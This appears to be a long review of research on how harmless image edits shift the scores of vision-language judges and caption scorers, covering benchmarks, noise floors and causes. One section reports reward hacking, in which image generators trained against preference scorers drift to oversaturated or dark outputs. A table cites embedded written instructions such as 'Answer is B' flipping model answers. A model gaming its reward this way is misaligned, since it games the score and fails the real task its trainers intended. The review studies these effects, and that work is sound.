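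The 6.6% in that check doesn't match the 8.3–8.9% the paper gives elsewhere for the same judge and change. The effect of a vertical flip also depends on the photographs. On three other collections, made for testing caption scorers, it was only 2.5–3.2% for the GPT-5 judge, while CLIPScore shifted by 7.0–7.4%. The evidence for a rise is consistent, but the size of the effect on the GPT-5 judge is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

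Agarwal and colleagues set the judge's temperature to 0 and stored each score for reuse. This makes the analysis repeatable, but it doesn't show how much a score would have differed on a second request. The medians are signed and all positive, so ordinary noise is unlikely to explain them.

### What the human check can confirm

Agarwal and colleagues ran the only one of the three studies in which people checked the altered pictures. Three annotators looked at each of 480 pairs and said how well the caption described each version and whether one version was better. A majority found both versions acceptable in 467 pairs (97.3%) and declared a tie in 464 (96.6%). Removing the nine pairs in which only one version was acceptable changed the median shifts by at most 0.3 percentage points.

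Only 160 of the 480 pairs involved the changes in the table: 80 vertical flips, 40 moved objects and 40 rotations. Another 160 were blurred photographs, and the rest had differently worded captions. Even if all 16 pairs without a majority for a tie were among the flipped, moved and rotated pictures, 90% of the pairs in that group would still be ties. The annotators therefore considered most of these changes harmless.

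However, a choice between A, B and a tie is a coarse measure. A 7% rise turns a score of 7 into about 7.5, and a person who would give two pairs those scores might easily call them equally good. The check rules out large differences in how well the caption fits, but not differences as small as the score shifts. Still, it's hard to see why turning a photograph upside down should raise the score for a caption as simple as "There is a dog" by half a point.

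### Could a harmless change reorder a leaderboard?

The most striking figure in Agarwal and colleagues' summary is that harmless changes can reverse a ranking in up to about 37% of cases. It comes from a measure they call the risk of ranking flip. Suppose captioning system A leads system B by 0.7 points on a 100-point scale. They draw two shifts at random from those they measured, add one to A's score and the other to B's, and count how often B overtakes A:

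risk = probability that (shift of B − shift of A) > 0.7.

The 37% figure for moved objects is from PAC-S, which isn't a VLM judge. For the GPT-5 judge, the risk was 23% for moved objects, 16% for vertical flips and 12% for rotations. FLEUR's figures were slightly higher, at 25%, 18% and 13%.

The risk depends on how much the shifts vary, not on their average. If every score rose by exactly 8 points, A would stay 0.7 points ahead. The risk also cannot exceed 50%, because both shifts are drawn from the same set and B is no more likely than A to get the larger one. Yet the paper states that the risk often exceeds 70% for CLIPScore and PAC-S when the gap is 0.3 points, which is impossible under this definition.

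More importantly, each draw represents a single picture, while a leaderboard averages over many. If the differences between two draws follow a bell curve, a risk of 37% at a gap of 0.7 points implies a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. Averaging over 1,000 pictures shrinks this to 2.1/√1,000 ≈ 0.07 points, a tenth of the gap, so B would almost never overtake A. The ranking could still change if the scorer reacted more strongly to one system's captions than to the other's. The measure can't detect this because it assumes that both systems' shifts come from the same distribution.

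The 37% figure is more relevant to decisions about individual pictures, such as choosing the better of two captions. Even there, it may be too high, because the measure treats the shifts in the two captions' scores as unrelated. Both captions describe the same picture, so moving the object would probably shift their scores in similar ways.

### Correcting the scores afterwards

Agarwal and colleagues also propose a correction that doesn't require retraining the scorer. It applies harmless changes to each picture or caption, measures how far the score typically moves, and subtracts part of that movement from the score:

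corrected score = S − λ(w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + …).

S is the original score, and each Δ is the median absolute change in the score under one family of edits, such as spatial or wording edits. The weights w set how much each family counts. The strength λ is the same for all pictures, and Agarwal and colleagues choose it so that the corrected scores still agree closely with those of UMIC and FLEUR. The correction penalises pictures whose scores are unstable.

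They report that the correction roughly halves the typical change in scores under spatial changes, from 5.4 to 2.7 for CLIPScore and from 5.1 to 2.6 for PAC-S. The reduction for FLEUR was smaller, from 3.2 to 2.3. They give no such figure for the GPT-5 judge, but report that its risk of a reversed ranking after moving the object fell from 23% to 10%. CLIPScore and PAC-S remained about as accurate at picking the caption that people preferred, with a change of less than one percentage point.

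It's hard to see how the formula could produce these reductions for flips. Suppose a photograph scores 0.80 upright and 0.86 upside down. The score moves by 0.06 whichever version is treated as the original, because flipping the upside-down version restores the upright one. If flips are the only change and λ is 0.45, the strength chosen for CLIPScore, the correction subtracts 0.027 from both scores. They become 0.773 and 0.833, still 0.06 apart. If a family includes several kinds of change, the two versions can receive different corrections, but the formula doesn't ensure that these bring the scores closer together.

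## What remains when quality changes and noise are controlled for?

Judges still react to harmless changes, but far less to a slight increase in brightness or colour than to a small added object. In the October 2026 study by Huang and colleagues, brightening the picture lowered five judges' ratings of editing quality by about a quarter of a point out of ten, while adding an unrelated sticker lowered them by about a point.

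Their benchmark, EditJudgeBias, tests whether the altered picture still deserves its old score and whether the score changed by more than the judge's ordinary noise. Hwang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues left both assumptions largely unchecked.

The dataset contains 1,196 edited photographs from five published collections, each with the original photograph and the user's request. The judge rates each edit from 1 to 10 on instruction following, editing quality (how good the edit looks) and detail preservation. The five main judges are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5-Plus and VIEScore, an older set of judging instructions that runs on GPT-4o. A sixth judge, Qwen3-VL-32B, serves as a replication.

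Ten of the thirteen manipulations alter the edited image, two add a sentence to the prompt, and one swaps the order of two candidates. Huang and colleagues measured score changes on 611 of the samples, agreement with human ratings on 624, and preferences on 616 pairs of edits.

### Does the altered edit deserve the same score?

Three VLMs served as checkers: Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and GLM-4V. Each checker saw the original photograph, the request, the edit and the altered edit, and answered whether the alteration changed how well the edit followed the request, its quality, the preservation of other details, or what the scene showed. The altered edit passed only if all four answers were no. Each checker examined 110 pictures per change.

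Huang and colleagues tested how often the checkers raise false alarms by giving them 780 edits that only re-saved an image as a high-quality JPEG. Gemini passed 99.6% of these, GPT-4o-mini 97.6% and GLM-4V 89.7%. The researchers then relied on Gemini and GPT-4o-mini and kept GLM-4V as a cross-check.

They also deliberately spoiled 93 edits to measure how often the checkers miss real damage. Gemini detected 46 of the 93 when a quarter of the edit was undone, 69 when half was undone, 88 when all of it was undone, and 91 when the edited area was blurred. GPT-4o-mini detected 83 of the blurred edits but almost none of the undone ones. Checking whether the requested edit is still there therefore depends almost entirely on Gemini, which missed about half of the edits that were only a quarter undone.

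Pictures with nine of the ten changes passed about as often as the re-saved pictures. The exception was the inset, an enlarged copy of the edited area. Gemini passed 91.8% of the pictures with an inset, and 87.3% in a second batch in which it passed every re-saved picture. An inset covers part of the scene and magnifies any flaws in the edit, so a lower score may sometimes be right.

People then labelled 30 examples of each change. They saw the edit before and after the change and answered "no", "slightly" or "yes" to whether it had affected how well the editing task was completed. Only "yes" counted as a failure. The inset failed in 2 of 30 cases. The sticker, box, caption and one other change had no failures, nor did 30 re-saved pictures mixed in as a control. When "slightly" was also counted, the inset failed in 11 of 30 cases, so Huang and colleagues report it separately and leave it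 out of their totals.

Thirty examples can reveal only large problems. Compared with 0 failures in 30 re-saved pictures, a change would need at least 6 failures in 30 to be statistically significant under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. The batch with the other five changes had no re-saved pictures, so their human labels have no baseline. The annotators also knew what the study was trying to show. Agarwal and colleagues ran a larger human check, on 480 pairs.

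The wording of the question matters even more than the number of labels. The instructions told annotators to answer "no" if the user had asked to remove a car and the car was still gone, even if overlays covered the picture. This wording suits the judge's rating of how well the edit follows the user's instruction, but the judge also rates appearance and the preservation of other details. A user who asked to remove a car could reasonably lower both of those ratings if the picture came back with a sticker on it.

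The automatic checkers did answer questions about appearance and detail, but Gemini's answers are hard to reconcile. It passed 98.2% of the pictures with a sticker when used as a checker, yet lowered their detail-preservation rating by an average of 1.46 points when used as a judge. The prompts differ, and the checker is given both versions while the judge is given only one. Still, Gemini either passed too many of these pictures as a checker or lowered their ratings too much as a judge.

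### Two noise floors

Huang and colleagues call the re-saved picture a sham, after sham treatments in medicine. The judge receives a new file that looks the same as the old one. The researchers get one noise floor by comparing scores for the sham with scores for the original edit, and another by sending 200 unaltered samples to each judge a second time.

The sham also serves as the point of comparison for six of the ten image changes, including saturation, the aesthetic filter and the sticker, so any effect of saving the file again largely cancels out. For brightness, the black border, the written keyword and the box, the altered picture is compared with the original edit.

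*Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) includes JPEG recompression, a form of re-saving, among the mild changes that can flip a VLM's answers. In EditJudgeBias, however, re-saving did not consistently raise or lower scores. When Huang and colleagues combined the five judges' scores, this sham edit moved the result by only 0.01 standard deviations, which is well within chance.

To calculate a floor, they take the absolute difference between the two scores for each sample, average these differences, and repeat the calculation on 2,000 random resamples of the data. The floor is the 20th percentile of the 2,000 averages. An image change clears the noise if

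lower end of the 95% interval for its average absolute change > the larger of the two floors.

For example, Kimi's floors for editing quality are 0.27 points (sham) and 0.18 points (repeat). Brightening changed that rating by 0.41 points on average, so the lower end of the interval around 0.41 has to be above 0.27, the larger floor.

This rule is less strict than it looks, because the 20th percentile lies below the best estimate of the noise. If the two averages were independent and equally precise, a change would clear the floor once it exceeded the noise by about 1.1 standard errors. A conventional 5% test would require about 2.8, so a result that barely clears the floor is weak evidence of bias.

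*MAWILE* (2026), an auditing tool for text judges, follows a similar order. It first repeats the unmodified items to measure consistency, then creates and validates the altered versions, and finally tests whether the verdicts stay the same.

An image change can stay below both floors and still shift scores significantly in one direction. Suppose a judge's noise alone produces an average absolute difference of 1 point, with rises and falls equally common, and brightening lowers every score by 0.25. If the noise follows a bell curve, the average absolute difference grows only to 1.02, which is almost impossible to distinguish from noise. But the average signed change is −0.25, which is easy to detect with 600 pictures because it is about five times its standard error of 0.05.

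### Small stickers and bright pictures

The table shows how editing quality ratings changed, in points on a 1 to 10 scale. Each cell gives the average absolute change, with the average signed change in brackets.

| Change | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5 | VIEScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation × 1.2 | 0.73 (−0.10) | 0.75 (−0.17) | 0.27 (−0.07) | 0.39 (−0.08) | 0.47 (+0.02) |
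| Aesthetic filter | 0.85 (−0.09) | 1.08 (−0.18) | 0.38 (−0.12) | 0.53 (−0.02) | 0.60 (−0.09) |
| Brightness × 1.2 | 0.85 (−0.22) | 0.75 (−0.25) | 0.41 (−0.22) | 0.57 (−0.25) | 0.60 (−0.17) |
| Black border | 0.95 (−0.45) | 0.81 (−0.34) | 0.43 (+0.02) | 0.78 (−0.44) | 0.77 (−0.31) |
| Watermark | 0.79 (−0.32) | 0.80 (−0.28) | 0.33 (+0.02) | 0.69 (−0.38) | 0.82 (−0.25) |
| Keyword | 1.27 (−1.07) | 0.95 (−0.77) | 0.66 (−0.58) | 1.08 (−0.97) | 0.95 (−0.55) |
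| Caption | 0.76 (−0.24) | 1.51 (−0.16) | 0.40 (−0.16) | 0.77 (−0.16) | 0.87 (+0.11) |
| Red box | 1.36 (−0.95) | 1.65 (−1.17) | 0.62 (−0.55) | 0.90 (−0.64) | 1.09 (−0.25) |
| Sticker | 1.35 (−1.06) | 1.55 (−1.41) | 0.91 (−0.88) | 1.37 (−1.26) | 1.08 (−0.82) |
| Inset (may change quality) | 1.62 (−1.17) | 2.17 (−2.15) | 0.92 (−0.81) | 1.37 (−1.03) | 1.08 (−0.15) |
| Sham floor | 0.77 | 1.52 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
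| Repeat floor | 1.03 | 1.30 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.38 |

Changing saturation did not move any of the three ratings by more than both floors for any judge. Brightness, the aesthetic filter and the black border did in some cases. For brightness and the filter, only Kimi, Qwen3.5 and VIEScore had average shifts above both floors. The border also moved GPT-5.5's rating for detail preservation by 1.35 points, while the higher of the two floors was 0.91.

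The sticker covers at most 4% of the frame, but it moved all three ratings of all five judges more than the filter, the watermark, the keyword, or any change in saturation, brightness or framing did. How much of the picture a change affects is therefore a poor guide to its influence on the score. Not every addition had a large effect, as the watermark and the caption lowered editing quality by less than 0.4 points on average.

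The strongest evidence of bias comes from the rating for following the instruction, because the human check covered the same question. If the instruction was to remove a car and the car is still gone, neither the sticker nor the keyword should change this rating. But the sticker lowered it by 0.63 to 1.04 points, depending on the judge, and the keyword lowered it by 0.17 to 0.67.

The brightness change moved the judges' ratings for following the instruction by only −0.11 to +0.08 points. The judges mostly lowered their ratings for appearance and preserved detail. Some of that drop may be fair, since brightening by a factor of 1.2 washes out the brightest tones and alters parts of the photograph that the user wanted to keep.

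The small drop for brighter pictures seems real for most judges. After Huang and colleagues removed the samples in which the change conflicted with or repeated the request, the sum of the three ratings still fell significantly for every judge except Gemini, by 0.33 to 0.69 points on a scale from 3 to 30. For the replication judge, the sum fell by 0.43 points with brightening, 1.40 with the border and 2.35 with the sticker. It rose by 0.06 with the sham, a change small enough to be due to chance.

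Combining judges doesn't solve the problem, because their scores tend to move in the same direction. Huang and colleagues put the five judges' scores on a common scale and took the median. The sticker still lowered the median by 0.45 standard deviations, the border by 0.15 and the brightness change by 0.07.

In Hwang and colleagues' study, brighter pictures and black borders mostly raised scores. Part of the difference may come from their choice of the most effective setting, but the tasks also differ. A judge of generated pictures can compare the picture only with the prompt, while a judge of edits also has the original photograph, so extra brightness or a border shows up as something the user didn't ask for. The same change can therefore raise scores in one kind of judging and lower them in another. EditJudgeBias tests each change at only one strength, so it doesn't show how much brightening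 it takes to lower a judge's ratings.

### Why was Gemini noisier when nothing changed?

Brightening changed Gemini 3.5 Flash's ratings of editing quality by 0.75 points on average, which is less than both of its noise floors for that rating, 1.52 and 1.30 points. This would be very unlikely if the noise had been the same throughout, because comparing a brightened picture with its original also includes the noise of two separate requests. The average difference should therefore be at least about 1.3 points even if brightness has no effect.

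The service may have changed between rounds of requests. Huang and colleagues reached the models through an intermediary that doesn't reveal the exact version, so an update could have gone unnoticed. This is more likely than the 200 repeated samples being unusually hard to score, because the sham floor is even higher than the repeat floor. GPT-5.5 has a smaller discrepancy of the same kind, with a repeat floor of 1.03 points and an average change of 0.73 for saturation.

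Gemini's settings may explain why it is noisy in general. Huang and colleagues requested temperature 0, but Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.5 Flash* tells developers to stop setting the temperature because the model "manages its own sampling". The model also reasons before it answers by default, so small random differences can grow over a longer output. But these settings don't explain why it would be noisier with unchanged pictures than with brighter ones.

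The floors therefore can't settle whether Gemini is biased. Brightness may affect its scores even though the changes didn't clear the floors, since the floors may overstate the noise in that comparison. The average change of 1.51 points for the caption doesn't show bias either, because the sham produced the same change. The signed shifts of −1.41 points for the sticker and −1.17 for the box are stronger evidence of bias, although a change in the service could have affected those too. On the third of edits that people rated highest, brightening raised Gemini's total by an average of 2.67 points, even though it lowered the total slightly in the main sample.

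A tester can guard against changes in the service by mixing the requests. Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, point out that even at temperature 0, a tester can attribute a difference to a particular cause only if the service stays stable. In their main study of text judges, they randomly assigned the requests in advance and spread them over twelve blocks of time. In an image test, the tester would send originals, shams and brightened pictures together in random order, so that a model update would affect all of them about equally.

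Usami and colleagues also gave pairwise judges two identical answers as a control, for which the only correct verdict is a tie. The two judges in the main study returned a tie for all 102 such pairs, under both sets of instructions. The same control would be easy to use with images.

### Agreement with people, pairs and leaderboards

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the image changes make judges agree less with human raters. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the judge and the raters put the edits in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. With the inset excluded, 34 differences in correlation were significant, and 33 of those were decreases. The box, caption and sticker lowered agreement in 16 of 45 comparisons, while the six other image changes did so in 13 of 90. Only the box had a clear effect across both collections with human ratings, after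 a correction for picking out the most extreme result.

Changing the brightness lowered the correlation by less than 0.01 on average. This doesn't rule out a bias, because a uniform penalty leaves the order of the pictures unchanged.

Huang and colleagues altered the output of one editing model at a time and left its competitors' output unchanged. On a leaderboard of 17 models, brightening moved the altered model by 0.3 to 1.7 places on average, depending on the judge. When the judge was GPT-5.5, Gemini or VIEScore, it could also change which model came first. On an eight-model leaderboard, brightening moved the altered model by at most 0.2 places and never changed the winner. The 17-model leaderboard has only about 23 edits per model, so close competitors can easily trade places.

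In pairwise comparisons, the sticker and the keyword tended to make the altered candidate lose, while saturation, the aesthetic filter and the watermark had little effect. Manipulations outside the image had larger effects. When the prompt included a false claim that 90% of people preferred the edit human raters had rejected, the judges' agreement with those raters fell by 19 to 29 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two edits reversed 60.9% of Qwen3.5's verdicts, compared with 10.5% when Huang and colleagues repeated the request unchanged.

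The table compares the judges on all three measures. The first two columns cover every manipulation except the order swap, including the two that alter the prompt.

| Judge | Average absolute change in rating | Average change in correlation with people, up or down | Preferences that survive a change of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.53 points | 0.027 | 80% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.71 points | 0.035 | 35% |
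| VIEScore | 0.73 points | 0.062 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.97 points | 0.047 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.29 points | 0.040 | 90% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that the three measures capture different aspects of a judge. Qwen3.5 is the clearest example. Its ratings were the second steadiest, but it reversed most of its preferences when the two edits swapped positions. The evidence for the other differences is weaker. With only five judges, one unusual judge can change the rankings. The first column also doesn't subtract noise, and its ranking exactly matches the order of the judges' average noise floors. Kimi may therefore rank first mainly because it tends to repeat its ratings, and Gemini last mainly because it doesn't.

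## Why do harmless changes move a model's answer?

The two main explanations are unstable processing and learned preferences. A small change to a picture can alter almost every number that a VLM computes from it, which can change a close decision. A judge may also have learned from human ratings that people like certain pictures, such as bright or colourful ones. Tests with factual questions support the first explanation, at least for shifts, crops and rotations. The evidence for the second comes mostly from specialised image scorers, which differ in which pictures they rate highly.

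### From pixels to an answer

Most VLMs process a picture in the same order. Software resizes it, or divides a large picture into tiles, and cuts the result into small squares called patches. A neural network called the vision encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that also depends on the other patches. A connector converts the embeddings into a form that the language model can process together with the question. The language model then calculates the probability of each answer.

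Resizing spreads a small change across the whole picture. Suppose the balloon picture is 1,000 pixels wide and the software shrinks every picture to 224 pixels. A two-pixel shift becomes a shift of 0.45 pixels, which a pixel grid can't represent exactly. The software blends neighbouring pixels in different proportions, so edges come out slightly lighter or darker.

When an image is resized, a border added beforehand makes the content smaller, and a crop makes it larger. A balloon that would be 45 pixels wide after resizing is 37 pixels wide if the image has a 100-pixel border on every side, and 50 pixels wide if the image is cropped to 90% of its width and height.

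When a model splits an image into tiles, a tiny crop can change the number of tiles. For example, a picture 900 pixels wide needs three 448-pixel-wide tiles to cover its width, but trimming four pixels reduces the width to 896, which needs only two.

The patch grid stays in place when the content moves. *RECAP* (2026) gives 14 by 14 patches as the typical grid for the models it tests, so on a picture 224 pixels wide, each patch would be 16 pixels wide. The table shows what happens to a distant balloon that is 12 pixels wide in the resized picture.

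| Shift to the right, after resizing | Columns the balloon covers | Patches that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66 to 77 | One (columns 64 to 79) |
| 8 pixels | 74 to 85 | Two, with half the balloon in each |
| 16 pixels | 82 to 93 | One (columns 80 to 95) |

The 8-pixel shift splits the balloon across two patches. The encoder can still combine the halves, because it relates patches to each other, but it starts from different numbers. The 16-pixel shift moves the balloon's patch one place along without changing its contents. A larger shift can therefore disturb the patches less than a smaller one.

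Brightening the image leaves the balloon in the same patch but changes the patch's pixel values. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large vision models from OpenAI and Meta with nine kinds of common edits, including brightness, contrast and JPEG compression. They found that the embeddings were generally not robust to these edits, which also reduced the accuracy of software that relies on the embeddings.

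### An old problem in image classifiers

Image classifiers had trouble with small shifts before VLMs existed. Many of them are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters everywhere in the picture. These networks are still sensitive to shifts because they also shrink the picture as they process it, for example by keeping only every second value. A row of values 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 then becomes 0, 1, 0. If the bright dot moves one place to the right, the network keeps 0, 0, 0 and the dot disappears. Most networks combine neighbouring values instead of discarding some, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

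*Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) cites 2024 work by Shifman and Weiss, which found that modern networks still struggle with small, realistic changes, and shows the same weakness in VLMs. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "yes" when asked whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies, but "no" after the picture was shifted two pixels to the left.

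### How often do answers change?

*Same Answer, Different Representations* reports a broader test of eight models from the Qwen3-VL, LLaVA-OneVision and Gemma 3 families. The questions come from SEED-Bench (multiple-choice questions about pictures), MMMU (college-level questions from many subjects) and POPE (yes/no questions about whether an object is present). The researchers took the most probable of the possible answers as the model's answer, so random sampling could not have caused any flips.

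The main results are for Qwen3-VL-2B on SEED-Bench, averaged over four runs with 3,500 pictures each. The model answered 61.7% of the questions correctly with unaltered pictures.

| Change | Versions per picture | Answers that changed | Pictures with at least one changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift by up to 16 pixels | 8 | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Padding or cropping by up to 16 pixels | 8 | 6.5% | 16.9% |
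| Shrinking to 90%, then enlarging again | 1 | 7.9% | 7.9% |
| Shrinking, then padding | 2 | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Rotation by 30° either way | 2 | 12.2% | 16.6% |
| Written instruction such as "Answer is B" | Up to 3 | 19.2% | 23.9% |

At least one change altered the answer for 37.6% of the pictures. That figure overstates the effect of harmless changes because it includes the written instructions, which always named an option the model had not chosen. The shifts also weren't quite like moving a camera, because the strip that left the picture on one side reappeared on the other.

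Shrinking a picture and then enlarging it to its original size changed more answers than shifting it did, even though resizing removes only some fine detail and leaves everything in the same place. This suggests that resampling matters even without movement. In a smaller test on 100 pictures, blur changed 8.0% of answers and JPEG compression changed 7.4%, while brightness and contrast adjustments changed at most 1.8%, so losing detail affected answers much more than changing brightness did.

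The kind of question matters too. When Rosenfeld and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on SEED-Bench, at least one shift changed the answer for 31% of pictures with counting questions, compared with 14% of pictures with questions about the overall scene. Counting often depends on small objects, which a patch boundary can easily split, but counting questions may also be harder in general.

The changes made some wrong answers right as well as some right answers wrong. For shifts, 694 answers went from right to wrong and 618 from wrong to right, out of nearly 28,000. Shifts therefore lowered accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points, even though 6.2% of the answers changed. The corresponding counts were 725 and 642 for padding and cropping, and 390 and 262 for rotation.

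### Close decisions and hidden movement

A decision margin measures how far the model's preferred answer is ahead of the runner-up:

margin = log(probability of the top answer) − log(probability of the runner-up).

Suppose a model gives its top two answers probabilities of 48% and 44%. The margin between them, measured as the natural log of their ratio, is 0.09. If the probabilities are 90% and 5%, the margin is 2.9. A crop that shifts the log ratio by 0.1 towards the runner-up changes the model's answer in the first case but not in the second.

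Small margins don't explain every flip, since a confident answer can flip too. In the butterfly example, the probability of "yes" swung widely from one small shift to the next instead of hovering around 50%. Across many questions, though, Rosenfeld and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between a model's confidence and the stability of its answer when the picture changed, so near-ties tend to flip more often.

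The model's internal numbers can also change while its answer stays the same. *Same Answer, Different Representations* compares the numbers for the original and altered pictures using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. Just before Qwen3-VL-2B answered an open question, the average similarity was 0.989 for shifts, 0.963 for rotations and 0.866 for written instructions.

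The researchers compared these differences with the differences between unrelated pictures. Shifts moved the internal representation of the model's written answer 4% as far as switching to an unrelated picture would, rotations 9%, and written instructions 78%. The 78% figure doesn't generalise well, since the equivalent for Gemma-3-4B was only 18%. Some of the movement may also come from differences in wording, because the model could phrase its answer freely.

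Some harmless changes to an image have to change the model's internal representation. If a balloon moves to the right, a model that can locate the balloon has to represent its new position. The change in representation becomes a problem when it affects the answer to a question that doesn't depend on position.

The researchers also measured patch-level disruption by summing the squared differences between neighbouring patches' embeddings. Shifts raised this total by 10 units on average, and by 15 when they changed the answer, but both averages had a standard deviation of almost 70. For rotation, the total changed slightly less when the answer flipped. These results are weak evidence that disrupted patches cause the flips. The researchers didn't determine whether the changes arise in the encoder, the connector or the language model, so the patch explanation is plausible but unproven.

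### Are larger models steadier?

In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, larger models were usually more accurate but not steadier.

| Model | Accuracy on SEED-Bench | Pictures with at least one changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 61.7% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.4% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.7% | 39.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 33.0% | 19.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 55.9% | 25.5% |
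| Gemma-3-4B | 47.0% | 47.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 53.0% | 67.1% |

The table leaves out Qwen3-VL-32B, whose accuracy fell to 44.1% under this scoring method. The researchers don't rely on its results either.

These totals include the written instructions, which a larger model might follow more readily. But Gemma's larger model was also less steady without them. Shifts changed 14.5% of its answers and 9.7% of the smaller model's. The LLaVA comparison is less informative. A model with 33% accuracy may be steady simply because it often picks the same option regardless of the picture.

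Other work doesn't show the same pattern. Rosenfeld and colleagues found that the smaller of two Qwen2.5-VL models was less steady. On a benchmark of difficult questions about ordinary photographs, at least one change altered the answer for 52% of pictures with the 3B model and 36% with the 7B model. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash handled shifts no better than the 7B model. Shifts affected 19% of pictures with GPT-4o and 17% with each of the other two, though the GPT-4o and Gemini figures come from only 560 pictures. Size alone therefore doesn't predict how steady a model will be, so a tester has to measure each judge separately.

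### Colour and shape under different light and angles

People usually recognise a white wall as white in the shade and a round plate as round from the side. Psychologists call this perceptual constancy. If VLMs lack it, a change in lighting or angle could change what they report about an object, as well as the score they give the picture.

*Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025; listed by ICLR 2026) tested 155 VLMs with photographs, videos and classic psychology experiments. Average accuracy was 72% for shape constancy, 59% for colour and 58% for size. The best models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored above 90% on some tests. Those models are now old, and the averages include many small models, so they are weak evidence of how the best current judges would perform.

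*AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) provides a newer and more controlled test. It uses computer graphics to show objects made of the same material under different lighting or in different shapes. In the simplest task, people and 12 VLMs saw a reference object and chose which of two others was made of the same material. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| | Lighting differs | Shape differs |
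|---|---|---|
| People | 77.3% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, the best VLM | 79.9% | 74.1% |

The best model performed about as well as people under new lighting, but less well with new shapes. People made many mistakes too, so perfect constancy would be an unreasonable standard for this task. Brightening a finished photograph is simpler than changing the light in a scene, which moves shadows and highlights.

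Larger models tended to do better in both studies, but neither study measured how often an answer changed when the light or angle changed. Their results don't contradict the results on stability, because a model can answer more questions correctly and still change its answers more often.

### Have judges learned what people like?

A judge could process a brighter picture correctly and still score it differently because training on human preferences led it to favor a certain look. Researchers can study this most easily in image scorers trained on people's choices between pictures, and two common examples are HPSv2 and PickScore. Like CLIPScore, they return a number, not text.

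Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, show how a scorer can pick up the human preference for attractive faces. They asked 47 people to rank faces by either image quality or aesthetic preference. Under both instructions, people tended to favour the faces they found more attractive, even among real photographs. The researchers then edited 40 facial attributes, one at a time, in 100 pictures. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score for four of the five scorers trained on human preferences, with coefficients from 0.49 to 0.68.

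This attribute wasn't among the top five for either comparison model, CLIP or LAION-Aesthetics. CLIP is the cleaner comparison because it measures how well a picture matches a text, while LAION-Aesthetics, like the model under study, predicts human taste. The study concerns faces, but the same design would work for brightness.

The evidence on brightness is mixed. In *Follow-Your-Preference*, Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) used nine scorers to train models that fill in missing parts of pictures. Training with HPSv2 led to bright, vivid, detailed results, while training with PickScore led to dim, muted, simple ones. A follow-up, *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026), reports the same contrast. The 2025 study identified the scorers' preferences from examples of the trained models' output, so brightness, colour and detail all varied at once.

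*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) tests scorers more directly by changing the skin lightness, background lightness, hue or sharpness of the same 210 photographs of faces. LAION-Aesthetics consistently gave lower scores for all four kinds of change. PickScore did so for three, ImageReward for one and HPSv2 for none. PickScore gave blurred pictures higher scores. A penalty for both lightening and darkening suggests a preference for the unaltered photograph rather than for brighter ones.

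### What happens when generators train against these scorers

Training an image generator with reinforcement learning can reveal a scorer's biases. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro with different rewards. When they used HPS, a scorer based on human preferences, Janus-Pro's pictures became unrealistically colourful. Adding a reward for showing the requested objects didn't solve the problem.

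When pictures were rewarded only for matching the prompt, they became simpler, with the main object at the centre. Pictures can therefore become more centred without any reward for human taste. One of the prompt-matching rewards came from an object detector, which probably works better on large, isolated objects.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, also found that training with HPSv2 produced oversaturated pictures. UnifiedReward, a VLM trained to score images, is closer to the judges discussed here, but training with it had the opposite effect and made the pictures unnaturally dark.

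Wang, Li and colleagues trace the drift partly to the training method, which compares several pictures for the same prompt and rescales their scores:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

If four pictures score 0.301, 0.300, 0.299 and 0.300, their advantages are about 1.4, 0, −1.4 and 0. Scores of 9, 5, 1 and 5 would give the same advantages, so a tiny bonus for colour can influence training as much as a large difference in quality.

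This amplification explains how a tiny bias can have a large effect, but not why one scorer pushes images towards bright colours and another towards darkness. Random errors would mostly cancel over many updates, so a steady drift suggests that the scores are slightly biased in one direction. These results don't show that the scorer would give a much higher score to a brighter copy of a single picture, or that general-purpose judges such as GPT-5.5 have the same biases.

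### Telling the explanations apart

The table shows what a tester would expect to see in several experiments if only one explanation applied.

| Experiment | Unstable processing | Learned taste |
|---|---|---|
| Brighten many pictures | Scores rise and fall about equally often | Most scores move in the same direction |
| Slightly brighten and slightly darken the same pictures | No regular pattern | Scores move in opposite directions |
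| Ask a factual question about the same pictures | Some factual answers change too | Only the ratings change |
| Shift pictures by half a patch and by a whole patch | Half-patch shifts may change more answers | No difference |
| Test a model before and after training on human preferences | The effect is similar | The effect appears or grows after training |

No single row is decisive. For example, a border makes every object smaller, so a judge might miss small objects more often and lower most of its scores, which would look like a bias against borders. In the patch experiment, the tester needs to measure shifts after resizing, since 16 pixels in the original file may be only four in the model's input.

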